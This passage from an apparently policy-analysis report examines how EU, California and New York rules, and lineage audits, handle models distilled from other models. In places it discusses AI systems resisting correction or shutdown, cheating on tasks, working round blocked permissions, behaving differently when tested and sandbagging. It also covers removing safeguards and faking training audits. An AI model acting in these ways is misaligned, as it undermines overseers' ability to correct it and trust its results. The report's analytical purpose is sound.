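Roughly two of the six operations compute the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to change the weights. Generating text requires only the prediction, so it takes about $2PD$ operations. For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, $P$ is the number of weights used per token.

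| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Counts in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 18\text{ trillion}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | $6 \times 32\text{ billion} \times 10\text{ billion}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | Yes |
| Generating that text | $2 \times 200\text{ billion} \times 10\text{ billion}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{21}$ | Yes, if it isn't public |
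| Pretraining the teacher | $6 \times 200\text{ billion} \times 30\text{ trillion}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | No |

The steps that count toward the threshold total about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a third of it. Distillation accounts for less than 0.2% of that total. If the teacher were ten times as large, or if the developer discarded nine answers for each one it kept, the total would still round to the same figure. A company that left the teacher's text out of its calculation would reach the same legal result.

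To push this student over $10^{25}$ FLOP, the developer would need about 11 trillion teacher tokens, which would cost $110 million at $10 per million tokens. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would total only about 1.4 to 3.6 trillion tokens if they had the average lengths implied by Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns.

Counting the teacher's pretraining compute would change the result, raising the total to about $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. But that compute is the same however little of the teacher's text the student trains on, so the total would be almost the same for a student fine-tuned on 1,000 traces, as s1 was, or for a model whose developer had unknowingly crawled a few web pages of the teacher's answers.

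A regulator could instead count only part of the teacher's pretraining compute toward each student, in proportion to the student's share of the teacher's output. If the teacher generated 100 trillion tokens for all its customers, the 10 billion in the example would be 0.01% of them, and the student's share of the pretraining compute would be $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is again too small to matter. This rule would cover almost no students, while counting the teacher's compute in full would cover nearly all of them, so the Commission had good reason to leave the teacher's training out.

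Leaving it out means that the threshold underrates students. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several. If the factor is three, the student in the example would be about as capable as a model trained without a teacher on slightly more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but only the model without a teacher would fall under the presumption. Better algorithms and cleaner data create the same mismatch, so distillation is one of several reasons a fixed number goes out of date. The Commission can adjust the number, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. A lower threshold would cover the student, but also every model trained with the same amount of compute and no teacher.

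The threshold is less of a problem for the largest accused models. A model with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, may well pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in its own pretraining, regardless of what it learned from Claude.

### Fine-tuning someone else's base model

Many student models are trained by someone other than the company that pretrained the base model. The s1 team, for example, downloaded a Qwen model and fine-tuned it. In the EU, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third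 of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other.

A third of the example student's pretraining compute is about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 600 times what the fine-tuning used. This comparison excludes the compute used to generate the teacher's text, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the weights.

Compute is a particularly bad measure of how much distillation changes a model. The s1 team nearly doubled their student's score on competition mathematics with seven GPU-hours of fine-tuning, or very roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP, which is about 100,000 times too little to meet the one-third test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports from legal practice that institutions had quickly made material changes to open-weight models with modest datasets and far less than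 a third of the original compute.

The Commission admits that few current modifications are likely to meet the test, which it calls mainly forward-looking. Since the test is only indicative, officials could still decide that a distilled model had changed significantly. But a developer who applied the test would reasonably conclude that it had no duties as a provider. The company that released the base model isn't responsible for what another developer later trained it to do.

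The draft guidelines went slightly further. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a company could have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the compute for the original training and its own modification added up to more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The corresponding section of the final guidelines covers only companies that start from a model already in the systemic-risk class. A company that modifies such a model and passes the one-third test takes on the duties automatically. A company that trains its own model on such a model's answers has not modified the original, so it does not take on the duties under this section.

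### California and New York

California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The list does not include generating training data or training a teacher. The example student's training compute would be almost 30 times below the threshold.

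Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also defines a frontier developer as one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. A company that buys Claude's answers has not trained Claude or initiated its training. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

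New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in 2025. A model counted as a "frontier model" if it used more than $10^{26}$ operations costing over $100 million, or if it was produced by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the definition of knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

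The final RAISE Act has no distillation clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment removed both the dollar threshold and the distillation route, and brought the definition of a frontier model closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the law's requirements don't cover distilled models. A distilled model whose own training passes $10^{26}$ operations presumably still counts as a frontier model.

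New York's loss of the clause probably matters less than it seems. The clause covered only supervised learning, so it would have missed students trained with the teacher as a grader. It also required the student to be smaller than the teacher, which would be hard to show for Kimi K3 because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. Regulators would also have needed to know that the teacher's training had passed $10^{26}$ operations.

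The cost condition was a further obstacle. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, and with each GPU performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, pretraining the example student would cost about $4.8 million and fine-tuning it less than $3,000. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* applies the $5 million condition to the cost of the distilled model, which would put the student just below the threshold. Skadden applies it to the cost of the distillation technique, which would put the student far below the threshold, even with $100,000 added for the teacher's tokens.

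The bill also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer with a single cheap student model would have been exempt. The clause would mainly have covered large developers that make small models from their own frontier models, which they are entitled to do. This was reasonable for a safety law, since a capable small model can be dangerous whoever owned its teacher, but it had little to do with the accusations against Chinese companies.

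### Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill

Congress is considering a rule about models descended from Chinese ones. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 already bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer and, more generally, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example to evaluate a model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

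The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 on 15 June 2026. Section 1651 is titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), which suggests that it builds on the existing ban. The section reportedly also covers models distilled from other models. It wasn't law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The two chambers usually negotiate a common text, so the section could still change or disappear.

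A ban on models descended from DeepSeek's would be much harder to apply than a ban on DeepSeek's own products, which carry its name. Suppose an American contractor fine-tunes a Llama model on a public dataset in which a tenth of the examples came from R1. R1's licence allows this, and the contractor may not know that any of the examples came from R1. A workable ban would have to specify how much R1 text makes a model a derivative, and whether a model trained on a derivative's output also counts.

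Officials would have better tests for this ban than for one protecting Claude, because R1's reasoning is public and the best published tests are good at identifying models distilled from R1. But an official who took Rawat and colleagues' ranking for GPT-OSS at face value could still wrongly ban that OpenAI model from the Pentagon as a Chinese derivative.

How far such a ban should extend also depends on its purpose. If it is meant to guard against hidden behaviour planted by a Chinese developer, the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that student models built on unrelated weights are unlikely to pick up that behaviour from innocent-looking text. They could still pick up anything visible in the text, such as political bias in R1's answers. If the ban is meant to deny Chinese developers business, applying it to students of R1 makes little sense, since DeepSeek earns nothing when someone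 downloads a public dataset.

### The case against reinforcement learning

Another kind of rule would depend on how a developer trained its model rather than how much computing it used. The concern is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result of a task, largely regardless of how the model reached it. Some safety researchers argue that this training is what turns a text predictor into an agent.

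The argument starts with next-token prediction, which gives a base model no reward for steering events towards any particular end. By contrast, when a model earns reward only if its program passes the tests, training strengthens whatever led to the pass, such as planning, retrying after a failure and working round obstacles. It also strengthens cheating wherever cheating succeeds. If the tasks are long and varied enough, the easiest thing for the model to learn may be a general drive to get results, which could put it in conflict with the people who want to correct it or switch it off.

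A developer could argue that its model is unlikely to have dangerous goals because nobody trained it on outcomes, and a regulator could impose fewer requirements on models with no reinforcement learning in their history. Officials would find it easier to inspect training records than to determine a model's goals.

This rule would miss DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning of their own, even though most of their training examples came from a model that did. When DeepSeek compared two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the one trained to imitate R1's examples outscored the one trained directly with reinforcement learning, so the rule would restrict only the weaker model.

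A cap on the amount of reinforcement learning would have a similar weakness. In the earlier pass@k example, about 35 times as many groups contained a correct attempt to reinforce after the student had been trained by imitation. A developer with a good teacher could stay under the cap and still produce a model that had learned a great deal from outcomes.

The rule could be extended to teachers, so that a model fails if any model in its lineage had outcome-based training. Applied strictly, nearly every new model would fail, because the web is full of text from models trained with reinforcement learning. The rule would need a limit on the amount or kind of teacher text. Long transcripts of an agent at work seem more worrying than short factual answers, but nobody has established where the limit should be. A developer that distills a closed model also can't know exactly how its teacher was trained,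 so it couldn't honestly certify that its own model passes.

### Whether imitation carries the risk

Defenders of a rule based only on the student's own training can reasonably argue that the student may not inherit the teacher's tendencies. Fine-tuning rewards the student only for matching the teacher's next token, not for succeeding at the task. The student may therefore learn what a persistent agent writes without acquiring whatever made the teacher persist. In a situation unlike any in the transcripts, it might fall back on the habits of its base model. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 picked up its style far better than its knowledge, which shows that imitation can be shallow.

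They can also point out that people learn from outcomes. Every base model trains on human writing, which is full of plans, ambition and deceit. If text from a goal-seeking author were enough to make a model dangerous, pretraining would already have done so, and reinforcement learning would not be the special danger described in the original argument.

Imitation also has the practical advantage that developers can read the transcripts before training and remove those in which the teacher cheats or exceeds its instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model may find a new way to cheat during the run and be rewarded for it before anybody notices.

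The opposing argument is that if a student keeps trying to get round a blocked permission because its teacher did, the harm is the same whether the student has a goal or is copying a pattern. Copying may also go deeper than surface patterns. To predict what a capable agent will do next across thousands of different tasks, a student may have to represent what the agent is trying to achieve, and it could then act on that representation in new situations. The experiment on gaming graders gives some evidence that habits transfer in this way, though its training data was far more concentrated than ordinary transcripts would be.

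The comparison with human writing is also imperfect. Reasoning models routinely record every step of a ten-hour programming job, including each failed command, which few people do. A million such transcripts would give a student model far more practice in predicting an agent than the web does.

Anyone who wants to rely on the student's own training record should have to show that imitation doesn't pass on the teacher's dangerous behavior. The best test would be to train one copy of a base model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning until both complete the same share of ordinary tasks. Otherwise, the weaker model can look harmless only because it gives up early. Researchers would then put both copies in situations absent from the transcripts, such as the tasks proposed earlier that have no honest solution, or an instruction to stop halfway. If the imitator behaved much better,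 the rule could reasonably ignore the teacher's training.

Those who want to restrict models by descent must show more than bad behavior in the imitator. They would need a third copy, trained on equally skilled transcripts written by people, to show that the teacher's reinforcement learning caused the behavior rather than agent work in general. They would also need to vary the amount of teacher text, because a rule that treats 1,000 traces like a million makes sense only if 1,000 are enough to pass on the habit.

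Until someone runs these experiments, a developer shouldn't offer "we used no reinforcement learning" as a safety argument for a student of a reasoning model. The developer can instead test the student's behaviour directly, and those results are useful whichever model was the teacher. But a model may behave well only when it appears to be under test, which is one reason people wanted an argument from training history.

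## Whether lineage can be recorded and checked

A law could deal with distillation directly by giving a model duties because of the models it learned from. It might require the developer of any student of a frontier model to run the same safety tests as the teacher's developer, for example. The clause that New York dropped was a narrow rule of this kind. A lineage rule can work only if four conditions hold:

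- Lawmakers can define descent.
- Somebody records it.
- Outsiders can check the record.
- Descent predicts risk well enough to justify the duties.

### Defining descent

The definition needs a cut-off, because nearly every new model has been trained on some text generated by other models. Lawmakers could base it on the number of teacher tokens, the teacher's share of the training data, the gain in ability, or the number of generations between two models. The table applies an invented cut-off of each kind to three models: a student fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces, as s1 was; a model whose teacher only graded its answers; and a student of a student, which is tested for descent from the original teacher.

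| Cut-off | 1,000 traces | Teacher only graded | Student of a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion teacher tokens | No | No | No |
| Over 1% of training data | Yes for fine-tuning data, no for all data | No | No |
| Gain of over 5 points on a test | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| At most one generation back | Yes | Only if grading counts | No |

At the average length of DeepSeek's examples, 1,000 traces contain about 5.4 million tokens. A token threshold low enough to cover a model trained on those traces would also cover almost every model trained on the web. DeepSeek's V3 would reach that threshold if one in every 2.7 million tokens of its pretraining data came from ChatGPT.

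The effect of a legal limit on the teacher's share of a model's training data depends on whether lawmakers count only fine-tuning data or pretraining data as well. The teacher's traces made up all of s1's fine-tuning data, but they would be only about 0.00003% of its total training data if its base model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. A developer could also lower the teacher's share by adding cheap text from other sources.

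Measured gain is closest to what a safety regulator cares about, and it is the only one of these measures that could cover all three cases. But measuring it requires training a second copy of the model without the teacher, or with a different grader. For a student of a student, both generations would have to be retrained. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from luck, since five points on AIME is one or two questions.

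Counting generations is simple, but a developer could evade a one-generation limit by training an intermediate model on Claude's answers and using that model as the teacher. Without a limit, the number of ancestors grows quickly. If every model has three teachers, a model can have up to 120 ancestors within four generations.

A more practical definition would depend on what the developer did deliberately. The developer would have to name every model from which it knowingly collected text, prompts or scores for training, whatever the amount. This covers the 1,000 traces and the grader, but not ChatGPT answers that a web crawler happened to pick up. If a model was distilled from another distilled model, its developer would name the immediate teacher, and readers could look up that teacher's own declaration. This definition is good enough for disclosure but too broad to trigger expensive duties,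 because it applies equally to 1,000 traces and a billion.

### What developers record now

Most public information about a model's training is in its model card, which the developer writes and releases with the model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general, unverifiable claims, especially about fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Those are the stages in which developers usually use a closed teacher.

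Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lets developers tag a model with its datasets and base model. The tags for related models mainly describe shared weights, such as a fine-tuned or merged copy, and developers can leave them blank. EU law requires a public summary of a model's training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, providers list the models on the market that generated training data for them, so a provider that had trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude.

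The House report of November 2026 calls for a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, under the heading "Know What Is Running", as Smalley reported. A bill of materials lists a product's components, in this case including its AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warn that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

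According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot base model. The public found out only after an outside developer identified the base model. A bill of materials would have disclosed the Moonshot model, but not any closed model whose answers Moonshot had trained on, because Anysphere would have had no way of knowing about it.

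Companies can at least list the models they run themselves. DoorDash told the investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses costing $5,000 or more.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a more exact record. The developer signs a statement listing the datasets, code, settings and hardware it used in a training run. The statement includes a hash of the finished model file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Altering even one bit of the file changes the hash, so customers can confirm that the statement belongs to the file they downloaded. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true.

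The teacher's owner also has its account records, which a distiller can't edit but which rarely show what happened to the text after delivery.

Incentives make the gaps worse, so voluntary records will be most complete for the uses that nobody objects to. A developer who trained on R1's traces under R1's licence loses nothing by recording it, but one who used Claude against Anthropic's terms would be creating evidence of the breach.

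### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor could check a developer's account of its training by repeating the whole run, but this would cost as much as the original. It wouldn't produce the same model either, because graphics processors introduce tiny random differences that accumulate. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only short stretches. They wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model, and their method has five steps:

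1. During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records its settings and which examples it used at each step, with hashes of those examples.
2. The developer encrypts this transcript so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The auditor checks that the initial weights are random, or that they come from a model with a valid transcript of its own.
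4. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between saved versions and picks the largest moves from each pass through the data.
5. For each of these, the auditor loads the earlier weights, repeats the $k$ steps on the recorded examples and compares the result with the later weights.

If $W_{t+k}$ is the developer's saved weights and $\hat W_{t+k}$ the auditor's, the stretch passes when the distance between them is small enough:

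$$d(\hat W_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for random differences that arise when training is repeated. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001, and repeating the entire run gave 0.955. An auditor who repeated the entire run and compared only the finished models would therefore reject an honest developer's claim.

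The check on the initial weights links each transcript to the one before it. A transcript for s1 would have to point to one for the Qwen model it started from. Long chains become unreliable because every transcript has to pass. If each honest transcript has a 95% chance of passing, a chain of ten passes about 60% of the time.

The bigger problem for distillation is that the chain only traces weights. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a transcript can't connect a model to a surrogate, a copy trained on the model's answers. A valid transcript for Claude would help Anthropic prove that it had trained Claude, but it wouldn't show who had trained on Claude's text.

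Dishonest developers can also fake transcripts. A developer with a finished model but no training history can invent initial weights 100 units away and place 200 false checkpoints, 0.5 units apart, along a straight line from those weights to the finished model. The developer then supplies training examples that barely change the weights. When the auditor repeats a stretch of training, the weights end up close to where they started, about 0.5 units from the next checkpoint, so the stretch passes if the auditor's tolerance is 1 unit.

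An auditor can stop this fake by checking shorter stretches, which allow a smaller tolerance. But Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found attacks that needed less computation and worked under many settings. Checking only the largest moves, for example, lets a cheat control which steps the auditor repeats. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how training reaches a good set of weights. Several of them had worked on the original proposal, which makes their conclusion more convincing.

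### Checking which data went in

Proof-of-learning was designed to show that somebody did the work of training. Enforcing a lineage rule requires knowing which data they used, and a developer with something to hide might use a lot of computing power to support a false answer. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed a set of checks for this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

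Their main safeguard stops a developer from inventing a suitable dataset after training. Before training, the developer hashes every example and combines the hashes into a random seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later replaces Claude's traces with human-written solutions in the declared dataset, the seed changes and gives a completely different order, which won't match the saved checkpoints.

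To test whether the order does match, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers recent examples better than others. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they define

$$M(d, W) = \bar L(W) - L(d, W)$$

where $L(d, W)$ is the model's loss on the example and $\bar L(W)$ is its average loss on examples kept out of training. In an honest run, $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on $d$ and then slowly declines. Straight-line fakes show no such jump. Transcripts glued together from two different runs show that the model has forgotten everything before the join. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the examples, and these checks add about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run.

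The jumps also give an upper bound on how much of the declared data a developer could have skipped. About 10% of the examples kept out of training have jumps in the lowest tenth of the range for such examples. If only 2% of the declared examples have jumps that low, the developer could have skipped at most about 20% of the declared examples (0.02/0.10).

Undeclared data matters more for distillation, since a developer hiding a teacher would leave its text out of the transcript. The memory test doesn't help, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to look for. Repeating a stretch of training can help. Choi and colleagues did this in experiments on GPT-2 and detected undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the declared data in one stretch. But they say their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches. This is a serious gap, since s1 needed only 1,000 traces.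 Those traces contain about 5.4 million tokens, which would have been about 1% of the roughly 490 million in each stretch, less than any addition they tested.

Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. The seed requires the developer to have all the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training text during training. An auditor therefore couldn't use the method to check the last stage of R1's training, or to find out which model graded a student's answers.

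*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a cruder trick, in which the developer hides the finished weights in the "data" and submits code that copies them out instead of training. If the auditor also monitors the developer's other computing, the developer has less computing power left for producing fakes of any kind.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

These checks require the developer to show an auditor its weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust. It estimates that this could verify practically every property of a declared run, including its data.

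A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure, because it shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a design called ZkAudit in which the developer first proves that a specific hidden dataset produced a specific set of hidden weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the weights. But proofs of training are still slow prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

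Liang and colleagues have the developer prove something easier, which is how well its model predicts text chosen by an auditor. Before the auditor chooses the text, the developer publishes a value that fixes the model's weights, so that it can't swap in another model later. The operations they measured took about a minute or less for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

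This does not prove how the developer trained the model, but it could let the tests for a model's teacher be used on closed models. Liang and colleagues' method can show that a model predicts the chosen text better than an earlier version does, the comparison Rawat and colleagues used to find R1's students. A suspected developer could therefore take the test without handing over its weights. But Anthropic would have to show the developer some of Claude's reasoning, and the developer might offer an earlier version that had already learned from Claude.

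Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a record of its inputs and outputs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) takes this approach, noting that zero-knowledge proofs for logistic regression have taken 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. It also warns that an attacker could replace a model's weights after the hardware has measured them, so the signed record has to cover the execution too. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that sends a certificate to the auditor during training and requires few changes to the developer's code.

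### Whose text it was

Even a perfect transcript proves only which text a developer trained on, not who wrote it. Suppose a developer asks Claude for 100,000 solutions, saves them in a file called "expert answers" and declares the file. The hashes would match, rerunning each stretch of training would give the right weights, and the memory test would find the examples where they should be, just as if mathematicians had written the solutions.

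An auditor who also had the teacher's logs could search the file for Claude's answers. A verified transcript would confirm that the developer had trained on the file, and the logs would show which answers in it came from Claude, so together they could prove a charge like Anthropic's against Alibaba. A neutral auditor could make the comparison without showing either company the other's records. If the developer had rewritten the answers before training, the auditor would have to rely on planted marks or tests of style.

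A provider could instead sign everything its model writes. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a certificate for each answer, tying the answer to the prompt, the model's weights and the hardware. No company sells this yet. The closest existing product is Anthropic's signature on Claude's reasoning, which doesn't cover the whole answer. Certificates would help an honest developer prove where its data came from, but a dishonest one would delete them, and text without a certificate could have come from anyone.

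### Honest, secretive and foreign developers

A university group that fine-tunes a Qwen model on R1's traces can record R1 as the teacher in a few minutes and give an auditor its transcript. It may want to do so if a customer such as the Pentagon asks what went into the model. But the group can't always name every teacher behind a public dataset, so the rule would have to allow "unknown" as an answer.

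A developer that wants to hide its teacher model can leave the teacher's text out of its records, relabel it, pass it through another model or buy it from a vendor. A duty to keep records would still help officials if the developer is within their jurisdiction. They could use an internal message or an employee's testimony to prove that a record was false and punish the developer for it, without measuring how the teacher's text affected the model. Several engineers usually work on a training dataset, and some of them would know that the record was false.

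A foreign developer that publishes open weights may never deal with the officials who want its records. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the year before the House report, according to Bot Mutiny, and anyone can download R1 without a contract with DeepSeek. Special hardware would not solve this, because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges, the hardware provides no information about data centres that don't have it.

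The US and China could agree to inspect each other's training records. China's Commerce Ministry says many American companies have distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026), so it would presumably expect to see those companies' records in return. Without an agreement, officials could bar domestic companies from using any model without a verified record. For now, that would rule out nearly every open-weight model, including American ones.

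### What descent predicts

Even complete and accurate lineage records would be a poor guide to a model's ability. A rule based on lineage would treat DeepSeek's smallest and largest distilled Qwen models the same way, though the largest did far better at competition mathematics. It also would not cover an equally capable model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. There is even less evidence that lineage predicts behaviour.

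Lineage records therefore can't fix rules that use training history to decide which models need extra safety work. They could still help auditors choose what to test. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows a model's training data can target the examination better. If the teacher often cheats on coding tasks, the auditor should look for cheating in the student. If teacher and student started from the same weights, the auditor should also look for traits that left no visible sign in the training text. For this purpose, it would be enough for developers to declare the teachers they deliberately used, and a mistake would do much less harm than if the declaration were used to determine which laws applied.

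Records could also give a cooperative developer modest support for a safety argument. A verified transcript can show that a model had no declared training on outcomes, but not that its teachers had none, or that the model would be safe if they had none.

### Testing models instead

Duties could depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. The House report gives an example of why this might be better. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, which matters equally whether the model learned the skill from Claude or from Zhipu's own training. The tests would have to include a version without safeguards, because researchers cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

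Regulators would lose early warning, because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts but can't test the model until it exists. If the first proper test comes after an open-weight release, people will already have copies. A test can also underestimate a model because the testers prompted it badly or the developer trained it to fail on certain subjects. Liang and colleagues' method would stop a developer from substituting a weaker model after seeing the questions, but it can't reveal an ability that the fixed model doesn't show in the test.

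Testing also has to keep up with thousands of fine-tuned versions. Regulators could test the main release and retest a version only if it is widely used or its developer claims a large improvement, though they would sometimes miss a small project like s1. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a test that finds no dangerous tendency is less reassuring than one that finds the model lacks a skill.

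### Regulating companies

A third approach puts duties on companies. A developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research could be required to run a safety programme, report incidents and protect whistleblowers across its work on all its models. Officials wouldn't have to decide which model descended from which, and the company couldn't avoid these duties by dividing one training run into several. But a spending limit would exempt the newcomers that distillation helps most, since a good student model can cost very little to train. It would also burden large companies with duties for harmless models, unless the heavier duties depended on test results.

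Governments can regulate foreign models through the companies that use them. In November 2026, US officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Qwen, could comply easily. A company that used Composer 2 before the outside developer identified its base model might not have known it had anything to disclose.

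Customers would also learn very little about risk from the disclosure. It would cover a small Qwen model that sorts support tickets, but not an American model fine-tuned on a million of R1's traces. Requiring companies to test a model in proportion to what they let it do would be more useful. A model that can only suggest a reply needs less testing than one that can issue refunds or change code, whatever its ancestry. But each company sees only its own use, so nobody would be responsible for what the same weights can do when someone uses them without reporting it.
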